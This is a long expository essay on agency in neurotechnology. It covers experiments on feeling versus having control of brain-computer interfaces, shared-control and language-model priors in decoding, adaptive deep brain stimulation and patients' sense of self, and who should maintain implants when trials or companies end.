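Bertoni and colleagues also had him judge the timing of his movements, and they included the comparison that Caspar's study lacked. He judged that the movements he intended happened about 498 ms earlier than they really did, and that the sleeve's random movements happened about 384 ms earlier. The researchers then looked for a similar rhythm in 30 healthy people who believed they were moving a virtual hand through electrodes on the scalp. Again, its timing was related to their ratings of agency. But in the trials they analysed, the decoder was not controlling the hand, and participants did not know this, so the rhythm was related to how much agency people felt over movements they had not caused.

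### Feeling without control, and control without feeling

These experiments provide good evidence that people can feel agency without having control. Some of Evans's participants felt they were steering a cursor that moved at random, and designers can produce the same illusion on purpose. *Mine Works Better*, a 2021 paper on BCIs in virtual reality, describes research in which a BCI produced false successes by responding as if it had detected a command when it had not. In one case, false successes raised the apparent success rate from 80% to 90%, and the average rating of agency rose from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7. False successes also helped people who had been bad at producing the right brain activity, but people who had been good at it got worse.

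There is less evidence that people can control something without feeling that they do. The delayed cursor went the way participants commanded, yet they denied being in control in 42% of the trials with the longest delay. Some of those denials were reasonable, since a cursor that lags by almost four seconds is hard to steer. Evans's reversed cursor is a less clear example, because participants' brain activity moved it against their aims, so they caused its movement without controlling it. In a more extreme example, some people with schizophrenia experience their own thoughts as someone else's.

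A company therefore has to measure both whether users control its BCI and whether they feel in control, because neither the feeling of control nor the decoder's accuracy is proof of the other. This is especially important if the software helps steer the cursor towards the target it predicts the user wants. Evans's results suggest that a user who sees the cursor reach that target will credit herself with the software's contribution.

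Felt agency still has some value as evidence. In Caspar's studies, where nobody manipulated the feedback, people who felt more control tended to have better decoders. The feeling also matters for its own sake, because a man who regains the use of his hand presumably wants to feel that he is the one moving it.

### Agency over decisions

Most of these experiments told people what to do, or left them only a trivial choice such as when to press a key. Kong argues that research on agency has therefore neglected the feeling of having made a decision, and proposes three levels:

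- *Decision-level agency* is the experience of forming an intention and committing to it.
- *Action-level agency* is the experience of starting and controlling a bodily movement.
- *Outcome-level agency* is the experience of causing something in the world.

Brad Smith could feel that he had made his chat app speak its suggested line about the carrots, but he might have felt less sure that he was the source of the decision to say it. Kong defines the action level in terms of bodily movement, so a BCI user who makes no such movement does not fit it neatly.

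Kong treats deciding as an action in its own right. Someone can decide not to answer a message, and feel that she decided, without moving. In an experiment Kong cites, people reported about as much agency when they believed their thoughts had triggered a sound as when they believed their movements had. In Kong's view, generative AI makes decisions more important to study because it can influence people before they act. Unlike a book or a search engine, a chatbot adapts to each reply, so it can affect which options a person notices and which reasons she finds convincing.

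Kong makes five predictions but reports no new data. The one most relevant to AI is that a chatbot's suggestions will weaken people's feeling that a decision came from them, but not their feeling that they caused its outcome. Another is that disrupting the parts of the brain involved in forming intentions will weaken the feeling of having decided but leave movement largely unaffected.

The first prediction depends on people noticing when something else has influenced their decision, but often they do not. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. A chatbot user could be equally confident that the chatbot's idea was her own. A low rating is also ambiguous, because Smith can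 admit that an idea came from his app and still endorse it.

A test of Kong's proposal would therefore need a measure of influence that does not depend on people's feelings. Researchers could have a chatbot recommend one of two equally good options at random and measure how much more often people choose an option when the chatbot recommends it. If the recommendation changed many choices but people rated those choices as entirely their own, ratings of decision-level agency would miss the influence that Kong most wants to detect.

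## How a brain-computer interface splits an action between user and software

The engineers who build a brain-computer interface (BCI) write the rule that combines the user's brain signal with whatever the software adds. This makes the software's influence on an action easier to measure than a chatbot's influence on a decision. So far, most users of these systems have been volunteers in small trials.

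### Where implants stand

Neuralink announced on 25 November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would let it start a pivotal trial of its implant in people severely paralysed by ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink Receives FDA Approval For 'Pivotal' Brain Implant Trial In ALS Patients*). A pivotal trial provides the evidence of safety and effectiveness that a company needs when it applies to sell a device. Neuralink says this is the first one for an implantable BCI in the United States. More than 30 people, including Brad Smith, have received the implant in its earlier studies in the US, Canada and Britain. Some typed up to 40 words a minute, according to MeteoWeb's *Neuralink ottiene il via libera della FDA per lo studio clinico decisivo* (2026).

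The FDA has not approved Neuralink's implant for sale. The company must still apply for premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices. unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026) cites an estimate that the review could take 12 to 18 months. Trial participants must have little or no use of their hands and a reliable carer, and should expect to commit about two years. Neuralink has not said how many people it will enrol.

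Synchron threads its electrodes through a vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. NEO, a device from Tsinghua University in Beijing, rests its electrodes on the membrane that covers the brain. Paradromics, like Neuralink, puts its electrodes into the brain. In 2025 it won FDA permission for a first trial in two people who have lost their speech. The company planned to start in early 2026 and expand to about ten people if no serious risks appeared, according to VietnamPlus' *Công ty đối thủ Neuralink được cấp phép thử nghiệm cấy ghép*.

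Electrodes close to the nerve cells generally record a clearer signal, but putting them there takes riskier surgery. A weak signal gives engineers a reason to let the software do more. Electrodes can also move after they are implanted. Within weeks of the operation on Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, some of the threads that carry his electrodes pulled back, which left him with fewer working electrodes. Neuralink changed how it processed the signals and reported that his performance improved.

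### From a brain signal to a moving cursor

Suppose a woman who cannot move her hands wants to open an email on the right of her screen.

1. She tries to move her hand to the right, and nerve cells in her motor cortex change how often they fire.
2. Electrodes pick up the voltage around them, and software counts how often it crosses a threshold in each hundredth of a second or so.
3. The decoder converts the pattern of counts into a speed and a direction.
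4. The software smooths this output and moves the cursor.
5. She sees where the cursor goes and adjusts what she attempts.
6. She opens the email by holding the cursor over it, or by attempting a click.

The decoder detects attempted movements imperfectly, and it never detects the wish behind them, such as a wish to open an email. Firing rates also drift over a session, so the software has to keep correcting for each electrode's average activity.

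Even without assistance, the software partly determines how the cursor moves. Many decoders smooth their output with a Kalman filter, which weighs each new reading against the velocity predicted from the moments before. This steadies the cursor, but it relies on the assumption that people seldom change direction abruptly. If the woman does, the cursor continues briefly on its old course.

### Blending two commands

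Shared control adds a second command, which the software computes from a prediction of the user's goal. A simple rule for combining the two is:

*u* = (1 − α)*h* + α*r*

Here *h* is the velocity decoded from the user's brain, *r* is the velocity the software proposes, and *u* is the velocity the cursor gets. The number α is the software's share of control, from 0, where the user steers alone, to 1, where the software does.

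Suppose the email is directly to the right, but noise in the signal makes the decoded command 3 cm per second right and 2 cm per second up. The software correctly predicts the target and proposes 5 cm per second right. With α at 0.4, the cursor moves right at 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 cm per second and up at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 cm per second. Its course is about 18 degrees off, compared with 34 degrees under the decoded command alone.

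Now suppose she wants an email on the left, but the software still predicts the one on the right. The decoder reads her attempt cleanly as 4 cm per second to the left, and the software proposes 5 cm per second to the right.

| Software's share (α) | Cursor velocity |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 cm/s left |
| 0.4 | 0.4 cm/s left |
| 0.6 | 1.4 cm/s right |

When the two commands point in opposite directions, the cursor moves in the direction she intends only if α is less than |*h*| / (|*h*| + |*r*|), which is 4/9 here, or about 0.44. If her signal were weaker and the decoder produced only 1 cm per second left, the limit would fall to 1/6. So a person with a weak signal, who stands to gain the most from the software's help, is also the least able to override it when it is wrong.

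α does not measure the software's share of the credit. If the user's and the software's commands are the same, the cursor moves the same way whatever the value of α. The software's proposal also depends on the user's own signal. The University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* describes a copilot (software that assists with a user's commands) that infers the goal from a video feed, the task, the user's earlier commands and the decoder's current output. A user could choose every destination while the software did most of the steering.

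### A copilot for a cursor and a robotic arm

Johannes Lee and colleagues tested that copilot at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and reported the results in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). Their BCI needs no surgery because it uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes in a cap. Three of the four participants had no motor impairment, and the fourth was a man paralysed from the waist down.

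Eye movements also produce electrical signals that an EEG cap picks up, so a decoder could learn where people were looking instead of what movement they were attempting, much as the wolf classifier learned to detect snow. To prevent this, the researchers ran training sessions in which the prompt's position on the screen was unrelated to the movement people were told to attempt. They then checked that nobody could reliably work out the position from the decoder's internal activity.

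In the cursor task, participants had 24 seconds to reach one of eight targets arranged in a circle and stay on it for half a second. With the copilot, the paralysed man hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate.

In the arm task, participants steered a robotic arm over a table. The software lowered the arm as it neared a block, and a camera system located the blocks and the crosses where they had to go. Once the arm came within 2.54 cm of an available block or cross, it picked up or put down the block automatically. In the blending rule's terms, α jumped to 1. The simplest version asked participants to move one block to one cross:

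| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Unimpaired participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In a longer version, participants had to move four blocks in a set order. The paralysed man took about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish without it, according to *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), a news release from UCLA's Samueli School of Engineering.

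The automatic grasp uses closeness to infer intention, so an arm that strays within 2.54 cm of the wrong block will pick it up. In four of the man's seven four-block trials, the researchers used a rule that also used the direction he was steering. The arm made three errors under this rule, twice failing to put the block down after reaching a cross and once picking up the wrong block. Participants in the four-block task could correct a misplaced block by picking it up again, but those in the one-block task could not, because putting the block down anywhere ended the trial.

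The study shows that a copilot can make a task possible for somebody, but it gives little evidence of how many people would benefit. The researchers tested two other people with paraplegia for a day each and did not continue, because their EEG showed no clear response to attempted leg movements. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández points out that the results come from one patient and that the tasks were not designed to resemble daily life. The blocks in the study were at least 12 cm apart, whereas a kitchen counter may have a dozen objects within a few centimetres of each other.

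Fernández also says the copilot helps without taking control away from the user. This is mostly fair, since the man's steering determined which block the arm reached. But for a few seconds he had no control over the arm while it was picking up a block he did not want.

### From attempted speech to words

A speech BCI starts the same way. The user tries to say a sentence, and electrodes over the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx record the attempt. At each moment, the decoder estimates the probability of each phoneme, the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes words. These estimates are often ambiguous, so a language model helps select the most likely words.

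Bayes' rule describes how to combine the two kinds of information:

P(*w* | *x*) = P(*x* | *w*) P(*w*) / P(*x*)

*P*(*w*) is the prior, the probability the language model assigns to a word *w* without any brain data. *P*(*x* | *w*) is the probability of the recording *x* if the user was attempting that word. The rule yields the probability that the user meant *w*, given the recording. *P*(*x*) is the same for every word, so it does not affect which word is most probable.

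Suppose a nurse asks a patient whether she agrees to a treatment, and the patient attempts to say "no". The recording of her brain activity is twice as probable if she meant "no" as if she meant "yes". But the language model assigns "yes" five times the probability of "no", because people usually answer such questions with "yes".

| | Brain evidence | Prior | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
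| Yes | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5/7 (71%) |
| No | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2/7 (29%) |

The device outputs "yes". Its software has worked correctly, and if five out of six patients in this position mean "yes", choosing "yes" on such evidence will be right more often than not. But the errors fall on the patients who mean "no". For the device to output "no", a patient's recording would have to favour it by more than 5 to 1. Earlier, a letter board restored a paralysed patient's ability to refuse treatment. This device would also let her communicate, but it would make refusing harder than agreeing.

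Engineers can reduce the prior's influence by raising it to a power λ between 0 and 1, which plays a role like that of α. In the example, "yes" wins only if λ is above about 0.43. With λ at 0, the device relies on the brain evidence alone and outputs "no", to which it assigns a probability of 2/3. This setting would work poorly for ordinary conversation, because many words in a large vocabulary sound alike. It seems right for a question about consent, because nobody should infer a patient's answer from what other patients say.

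Researchers also have to limit the prior when they want to know what came from the brain. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a decoder would pick up silent counting by asking two people to count coloured shapes on a screen. Because a standard language model might have supplied "four" after "three" by itself, they used one that contained only numbers and treated each word separately, so it could not favour a rising sequence. The decoded numbers still tended to rise during the count, which is good evidence that the order came from the participants.

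### Output that nobody intended

A prior can change a word the user meant to say. A speech BCI may also produce words when the user did not mean to speak, because some of the brain areas it records from are active when people listen, read or talk to themselves.

Silva, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex*, studied this in a man and a woman who could not speak after having strokes. Both had electrodes on the surface of the brain and used a system limited to ten words. One program detected possible attempts to speak. A second, trained on examples of listening, reading and attempted speech, checked each detection before a third selected the word.

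The system produced no false output during 63 minutes of reading articles and listening to podcasts, or during six minutes of the man silently recalling memories. When Silva and colleagues removed the second program and retrained the detector on attempted speech alone, the recordings set off false detections as often as once every 27 seconds for the woman and once every three minutes for the man. With the safeguards, the system detected 96% of the man's real attempts to speak and 98% of the woman's, which was not significantly worse than without them. It wrongly detected one of the man's laughs as an attempt to speak.

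An hour without errors is encouraging, but it is a short test. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, no errors in 63 minutes is compatible with a true rate of up to about one every 21 minutes. That could mean dozens of interruptions a day, each in the user's voice.

Silva and colleagues think it unlikely that a device like theirs would reveal what the user was hearing or reading. They could not decode words people read, and the woman's temporal lobe was the only place from which they could decode words people heard. A false detection would therefore usually produce an irrelevant word. Their conclusion may not apply to electrodes that penetrate the brain. Kunz and colleagues used such electrodes and identified with 92% accuracy which of seven words one woman was hearing, although they had trained that decoder on listening data.

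Kunz and colleagues studied inner speech, the private, silent talking that many people do in their heads, in four people with ALS or a stroke. Motor cortex activity during inner speech resembled a weaker version of the activity during attempted speech, similar enough that decoders trained only on attempted speech could partly decode inner speech. With three participants, they built a BCI that decoded sentences people imagined saying. It got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and between 26% and 54% with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

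Those participants were imagining the sentences on purpose, so they were not trying to keep them private. To test whether a BCI could also decode thoughts that people did not intend to share, Kunz and colleagues had one woman memorise three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. Activity in a speech area indicated which arrows she was remembering, probably because she was repeating "up, right, up" to herself. The effect disappeared when she had to copy a pattern of lines, which is easier to remember as a picture. When participants thought freely about a question, such as their favourite film quotation, the decoder produced mostly gibberish. This BCI could pick up fragments of verbal thinking, but nobody has shown that it can transcribe a person's train of thought.

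Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. For BCIs that decode attempted speech, they trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This blocked inner speech effectively without making attempted speech harder to decode, though they tested it only on recordings. For BCIs that decode inner speech, they had a user unlock the device by thinking of a keyword. In live tests with one woman, the system correctly detected the keyword, or its absence, 98.75% of the time.

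The keyword matters because users have good reasons to want inner speech decoded. Attempting to speak tires people with partial paralysis and can produce distracting noises, and the participants who tried both preferred inner speech. But inner speech is harder to keep private, because a person can stop attempting to speak more easily than she can stop thinking in words. Once she has unlocked the device, it could output a stray remark to herself along with the sentence she meant to say.

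### When the software's share matters

The strongest argument for letting software share in an action is that it lets people do more. The paralysed man in the UCLA study moved no blocks on his own and ten with the copilot. He still seems to have been in control when the software closed the gripper, since people with healthy arms do not plan the movement of each finger either. If he wanted a cup of tea, he would mainly care that the arm picked up his cup rather than somebody else's.

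Software can take over more of the means of an action than of its ends, but people disagree about which is which. Spelling is only a means for someone writing a shopping list, while for a poet the exact word may be the end itself. Nancy Smith, who was paralysed in a car crash, used an implant to play simple tunes by imagining an on-screen keyboard. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* reports that it seemed to her as if the piano played itself. Her impression does not establish how much the software contributed, but a pianist has reason to care about the timing of each note, while someone opening an email would not be bothered about timing.

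A user can delegate less of speaking to the software than of grasping, because other people hold her to what she says and may act on it before she can correct it. Software that corrects a garbled "tomorow" to "tomorrow" helps her say what she was saying, but if it turns her "no" into "yes", it changes what she did. A designer should therefore consider what the software can change as well as how often it changes something.

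### Confirmation, veto and an adjustable share

One protection is confirmation, in which the device shows the user a sentence and speaks it only after she approves. This is level 5 on the ten-point scale of automation. Suppose a BCI gets 10 sentences in 100 wrong and misreads her approval or refusal 5% of the time. On average, the device would then speak only 0.5 wrong sentences in 100, but it would also block 4.5 correct ones, which she would have to repeat.

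This assumes that the two kinds of error are independent. If the device decodes her approval with the same language model, a prior that favours "yes" could cause it to output a "yes" she did not intend and then to misread her response as approval. Confirmation is more reliable through another signal, such as an eye movement, for people who can still produce one.

A veto is faster than confirmation because the device speaks unless the user stops it. But it treats silence as approval, and a BCI user may be slow to object. After detecting an attempt, Silva's system recorded for at least three seconds before it selected a word. If a user had three seconds to say "stop" through such a system, the device would speak her sentence before it registered her veto. Vetoes suit actions that she can undo, like putting a block on the wrong cross. Confirmation suits consent to surgery or a message to an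 employer, where a mistake does far more harm than a delay of a few seconds.

Users also differ in how they weigh speed against accuracy. Silva and colleagues asked their two participants whether they would accept a delay of one to two seconds in exchange for fewer false outputs. The man wanted the delay in every situation. The woman wanted it for formal occasions, such as a presentation at work, but strongly preferred an instant system for informal ones, even if it sometimes produced false outputs. A single setting chosen by the manufacturer would have suited only one of them.

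Preferences can also change with time. In *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (2026), researchers worked with one participant over 22 months to design the screen of a speech and cursor BCI that he used at home, and changed it as his needs changed. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), a user rated decoded sentences on a scale from fully correct to incorrect. Such ratings are valuable because only the user knows what he meant to say. They come too late to stop a wrong sentence, but they could show that the software's share of the action is too high.

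Engineers could also let α vary automatically. *Shared Autonomy for Neurally Controlled Systems*, a thesis on BCI copilots, warns that a fixed amount of assistance can override what the user intends. It proposes that the software step in only when its own action would likely turn out better than the user's, judged without assuming a particular goal. This should prevent some of the tug-of-war in the email example, because a push to the right is no improvement if she may want either email.

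A noisy signal and a deliberate change of mind can still look the same to a decoder. If the cursor veers left, the user may have chosen the other email, or the decoder may have misread her signal. Software that corrects every departure from its prediction will also override her changes of mind, but she will get little help if it never corrects any. She therefore needs a way to lower α herself that works even when α is too high. If she can reach the settings only with the assisted cursor, software that keeps pulling it towards her email will also pull it away from the settings.

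## How brain stimulation and dependence on manufacturers affect users

Someone who steers a cursor through a BCI can see when it goes the wrong way and correct it. Deep brain stimulation (DBS) works in the opposite direction, sending electrical pulses into the brain, and a user may be unable to tell which changes in her movements or mood they cause. Surgeons implant thin electrodes in brain areas that control movement and connect them by a wire to a battery-powered stimulator under the skin near the chest, as Sharp HealthCare's *Next-gen tech a boon for movement disorder symptoms* (2026) explains. The pulses calm abnormal brain activity linked to symptoms such as tremor and stiffness. Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, estimate that surgeons have implanted at least 300,000 DBS devices.

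A conventional stimulator delivers the same pulses all day. A clinician chooses the settings, and patients can adjust the current within limits, according to *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming*. A closed-loop stimulator, which doctors usually call adaptive, changes the current by itself.

### How a stimulator adjusts itself

In many people with Parkinson's disease, brain activity at 13 to 30 cycles per second, called beta activity, grows stronger as movement becomes slow and stiff. An adaptive stimulator measures this activity near its electrodes and uses a rule to adjust stimulation in response. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes a common rule with two thresholds. The clinician records the range of the patient's beta activity and sets one threshold a fifth of the way up the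 range and the other a fifth of the way down from the top. If the activity varies between 10 and 60 units, the thresholds are 20 and 50.

| Beta activity | What the stimulator does |
|---|---|
| Above 50 | Gradually raises the current, up to a maximum set by the clinician |
| Between 20 and 50 | Leaves the current as it is |
| Below 20 | Gradually lowers the current, down to a minimum set by the clinician |

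These changes take minutes. The patient does nothing to bring them about and may not notice them.

The rule responds to beta activity, which is only a sign of the symptoms. Movement and the heartbeat can disturb the recording, and some patients have little beta activity to record. Across patients, beta activity explains only about 17% to 20% of the variation in the severity of motor symptoms. Koeglsperger and colleagues point out that this figure does not measure how well beta activity tracks changes in a single patient's symptoms, which is what the device needs.

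In Tomorrow Edition's *The Pros and Cons of Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation (aDBS)* (2026), a patient named Benjamin, who had long championed adaptive stimulation, described how it failed him. For several weeks his device often detected too little beta activity and cut the current to its minimum, which suited him only when he was asleep. He shuffled, moved more slowly, slurred his speech and fell a few times. With conventional stimulation he could have turned the current up a little, but in adaptive mode only his clinic could change the settings, so he switched the device back to continuous stimulation. This is one case, and he may be wrong about why he got worse, but his device had no way to take into account the symptoms he noticed.

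Remote programming could spare patients like him some trips to the clinic. In a randomised trial that the manufacturer Abbott presented to Fleeting's meeting, patients whose clinicians adjusted their stimulators over the internet improved about 15 days sooner than those who had to come in. But the clinician still makes the decision, and the patient also depends on the manufacturer's online service.

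### What adaptive stimulation has achieved

*Neurotech has a timing problem* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) reports that the FDA approved an adaptive feature for Medtronic's stimulators to treat Parkinson's disease on 20 February 2025. The main evidence comes from ADAPT-PD, a Medtronic-sponsored trial of 68 people who already had deep brain stimulation. With the two-threshold rule, participants gained an average of 1.4 hours a day in which they moved well without troublesome involuntary movements. Individual results varied widely, and 22 people did better than on continuous stimulation while 13 did worse.

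Koeglsperger and colleagues consider the average gain close to the smallest that matters to patients. They also note that the analysis left out about a third of the patients enrolled, because these patients could not tolerate adaptive stimulation or their brain signals were too poor. Participants knew when they were on adaptive stimulation, which may have affected their diary entries. Adaptive stimulation seems to help some patients, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

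Participants were also almost as likely to choose an adaptive mode that gave them fewer good hours as one that gave them more. They may have valued something the diaries didn't record, such as steadier symptoms or more confidence, or they may have expected the newer treatment to be better. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, found that six of eight patients chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, but those patients also knew which mode they were using.

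A blinded study of walking at the University of California, San Francisco, tested a stimulator that changed the current as each leg swung forward. The study had only five participants, who reported fewer falls, and those who finished it chose to keep adaptive stimulation for more than a year afterwards, according to New Atlas' *Brain pacemaker could help Parkinson's patients walk again*. Researchers are also testing stimulation for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), but automatic adjustment for mood is still exploratory.

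### Feeling restored or estranged

In interviews, DBS users vary widely in how they say the treatment affected their sense of self. In *A Distressed Mind in a Repaired Body?* (2006), Michael Schüpbach and colleagues reported on 29 people with Parkinson's disease whose movement had improved greatly. About two-thirds said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after the operation. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's for *I Miss Being Me* (2017). Some missed the person they had been, while others felt unlike themselves because their energy and abilities had suddenly returned.

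Sanneke de Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had deep brain stimulation (DBS) for OCD. Many were less anxious and more confident, and some felt they had become more themselves. Fleeting and colleagues also describe research in which people with Parkinson's said DBS had restored parts of their identity that mattered to them. But one person treated for depression told Eran Klein and colleagues (2016) that it had become hard to separate the self from the depression and the device.

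People can feel less like agents even as they become able to do more. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) give the example of a woman with Parkinson's disease who moves better with an implant but feels alienated from it.

### The dispute over personality change

Gilbert later argued that ethicists had made too much of such reports. With John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen, he reviewed more than 1,500 articles for *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* (2018). They found a growing number of theoretical papers about changes to personality, identity and agency, but very few studies with evidence from patients. Many claims rested on single cases. The three still thought such changes could be a serious concern, and called for better ways to measure them.

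Interviews are hard to interpret, even when there are many of them. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* notes that a patient may use "autonomy" to mean independence when the researcher means self-determination. A patient may also change for reasons other than the stimulation. Doctors often reduce Parkinson's medication after the operation, the disease progresses, and a husband who has cared for his wife for ten years may not know how to adjust when she can suddenly manage alone.

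Jonathan Pugh and colleagues replied in *Deflating, but Not Bursting, the Bubble* that the trials Gilbert's group wanted might not be able to show whether stimulation directly changes personality. For example, switching the current off for a day would not reveal a change that had developed over months. They also thought it was more important to ask whether a change matters morally, whatever its cause. If a man gambles away his savings after an operation, his family needs help whether the current, the medication or his new freedom caused it.

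The interviews cannot establish how often DBS changes people, and a doctor who told patients to expect a new personality would be going beyond the evidence. Such warnings could do harm, since a US survey that Fleeting and colleagues describe found that the public already sees DBS as the riskiest and least acceptable form of brain stimulation. But the interviews show that some patients have experiences that movement tests don't detect, so clinics have good reason to ask about them before and after surgery.

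### Relational agency and the Agency Map

In *Staying in the Loop* (2017), Sara Goering, Eran Klein and colleagues considered how closed-loop devices might affect psychiatric patients. Few people with Parkinson's want to control their tremor consciously rather than have it stop, but people do take part in managing their moods. A device that managed moods automatically could leave them out of something they care about. Suppose a woman with a stimulator for depression goes to her father's funeral. If the device classified her grief as a relapse and raised the current, she might feel oddly calm and not know why.

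Goering's group answered this worry with a relational account of agency, which holds that people normally act with support from others. A friend who says "you've been snapping at everyone this week" can help someone act as she wants to. In *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency*, Goering, Brown and Klein (2021) compare a neural device to a caregiver who helps a disabled person act. They propose that users learn to reflect on what the device does to them, adapt to new circumstances and use feedback from people close to them. The woman at the funeral could ask her sister whether she seemed herself, and then ask her doctor to check the device's record.

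Some critics thought this account left out the illness. Christian Ineichen and Markus Christen, in *Hypo- and Hyperagentic Psychiatric States* (2017), drew attention to how psychiatric illness itself affects agency. Severe depression can leave a patient unable to get out of bed, so a device that acts without her help may give her more agency than it takes away. The comparison with a caregiver is also limited, because a caregiver who goes too far can hear an objection and apologise, but a stimulator cannot. In Darwall's terms, the user can make demands only on those responsible for it, such as her doctor and the manufacturer.

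Schönau, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Mapping the Dimensions of Agency*, brought several of these concerns together in an "Agency Map". It has four dimensions, which they think ethicists should examine together because each can affect the others. Applied to the woman at the funeral, they would raise these questions:

- *Authenticity*: is the calm she feels her own?
- *Privacy*: who can see the recordings of her brain activity?
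- *Self-trust*: can she still rely on her own sense of how she is doing?
- *Responsibility*: if she says something cruel while the current is too high, how far is she to blame?

Roskies (2021), in *Dimensions of Agency*, welcomes the map's inclusion of trust, which ethicists had largely ignored. Walton (2021), in *The Development of Self-Trust in DBS Patients*, notes that the map discusses trust only for BCI users who receive sensory feedback. DBS users arguably need self-trust more, because they usually get no signal that the current has changed. The map works best as a list of things to ask about. It does not settle conflicts between dimensions, for instance when sharing more recordings with her doctor would help the woman trust her own judgement but reduce her privacy.

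It is harder to consent to a device that can learn. Tesink and colleagues imagine a patient who agrees to an implant that will steady her mood much as antidepressants would. Months later, its self-learning software learns to prevent an episode of depression by stimulating her brain's reward circuits, which makes her euphoric and impulsive. They compare this to a surgeon who has permission to remove a cyst but also performs a second, non-urgent procedure while the patient is unconscious. They argue that agreeing to automatic adjustment does not mean agreeing to everything the software might do. The argument applies much less to a device like Benjamin's, which only adjusted the current within limits his clinic had set.

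### Rita Leggett and the NeuroVista trial

Users also depend on whoever keeps the device working. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant made by the American company NeuroVista. The implant recorded from electrodes on the surface of her brain, without stimulating it, and sent the readings to a handheld unit. The unit warned her when a seizure was likely, so that she could take medication or get somewhere safe. She still made every decision herself, and with the device she felt able to do things that epilepsy had kept her from doing.

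NeuroVista ran out of money, and its 15 trial participants were advised to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband tried to keep hers and were willing to remortgage their house, but she had to give it up. Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook tell her story in *How I Became Myself After Merging with a Computer* (2023). She felt that she and the device had become one, and she grieved for it. She also lost its seizure warnings, so she suffered a loss whether or not the device was literally part of her.

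Not everyone in the trial shared her experience. Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six participants, and some reported a stronger sense of control, while others described distress and a loss of control. Requiring everyone to keep the implant would have been as wrong for the distressed participants as compulsory removal was for Leggett.

Leggett had almost no control over whether she could go on using the device, though she had a great deal over how she used it. She had agreed to take part in an experiment that would eventually end, and leaving an implant in someone's head with nobody to maintain it can be dangerous. But she agreed before she could know what living with the device would be like, and because the company failed, she never had the option of keeping it with proper medical care.

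### The Argus II retinal implant

The Argus II was an approved product, so its users did not rely on a research team's goodwill. Second Sight, a Californian company, designed it for people blinded by a retinal disease. A camera on glasses sent images to a processor worn on the body, which drove 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patterns of light that could help them find a doorway or follow a kerb. More than 350 people received one.

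Second Sight stopped making the device in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris described the consequences in *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022). When Jeroen Perk's processor broke, the company could not help him, and he got his artificial vision back only because he found a spare. Ross Doerr needed a brain scan, but his doctors could not reach anyone at Second Sight to confirm how to do it safely with the implant.

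Unlike Leggett, these users kept their implants. But they could not make the parts, repair the software or supply the technical information a hospital needed, so in practice the company still controlled whether the devices were useful. FDA approval had not changed this, because finding a device safe and effective does not guarantee that its maker will stay in business.

### Who should keep a device working

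Trial participants face this risk even if the manufacturer survives. Fleeting and colleagues explain that insurers can refuse to pay for maintaining a device because it is still experimental, and manufacturers may stop making compatible parts or software. The participants in the San Francisco walking study, for example, used a research stimulator and extra electrodes that are not part of ordinary care. If a device like theirs broke and nobody would pay to replace it, a user would lose abilities the trial had restored. Fleeting and colleagues call such losses "deprivation harms", and suggest that the groups running a trial could be liable for negligence if they had a duty to prevent the loss.

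The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research, already requires sponsors and researchers to arrange before a trial for participants to keep getting a treatment afterwards if they still need it and it has proved beneficial and reasonably safe. An ethics committee can approve exceptions. The public seems to agree with the general idea. In preliminary results from a nationally representative survey, 77% of respondents rejected the view that participants alone should be responsible for maintaining a beneficial device after a trial. That leaves open whether the manufacturer, the research funder, insurers or the state should pay.

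A duty that falls only on the manufacturer would not have helped Leggett, because a bankrupt company cannot honour it. Regulators or funders could instead require the company to set money aside before the first operation, or to buy insurance that pays for batteries, repairs and removal. The company could also deposit its software and technical documents with an independent body, which would release them if the company closed. Doerr's doctors needed only information, so access to those documents might have been enough for them. Common standards for connectors and batteries would let one manufacturer replace another's parts.

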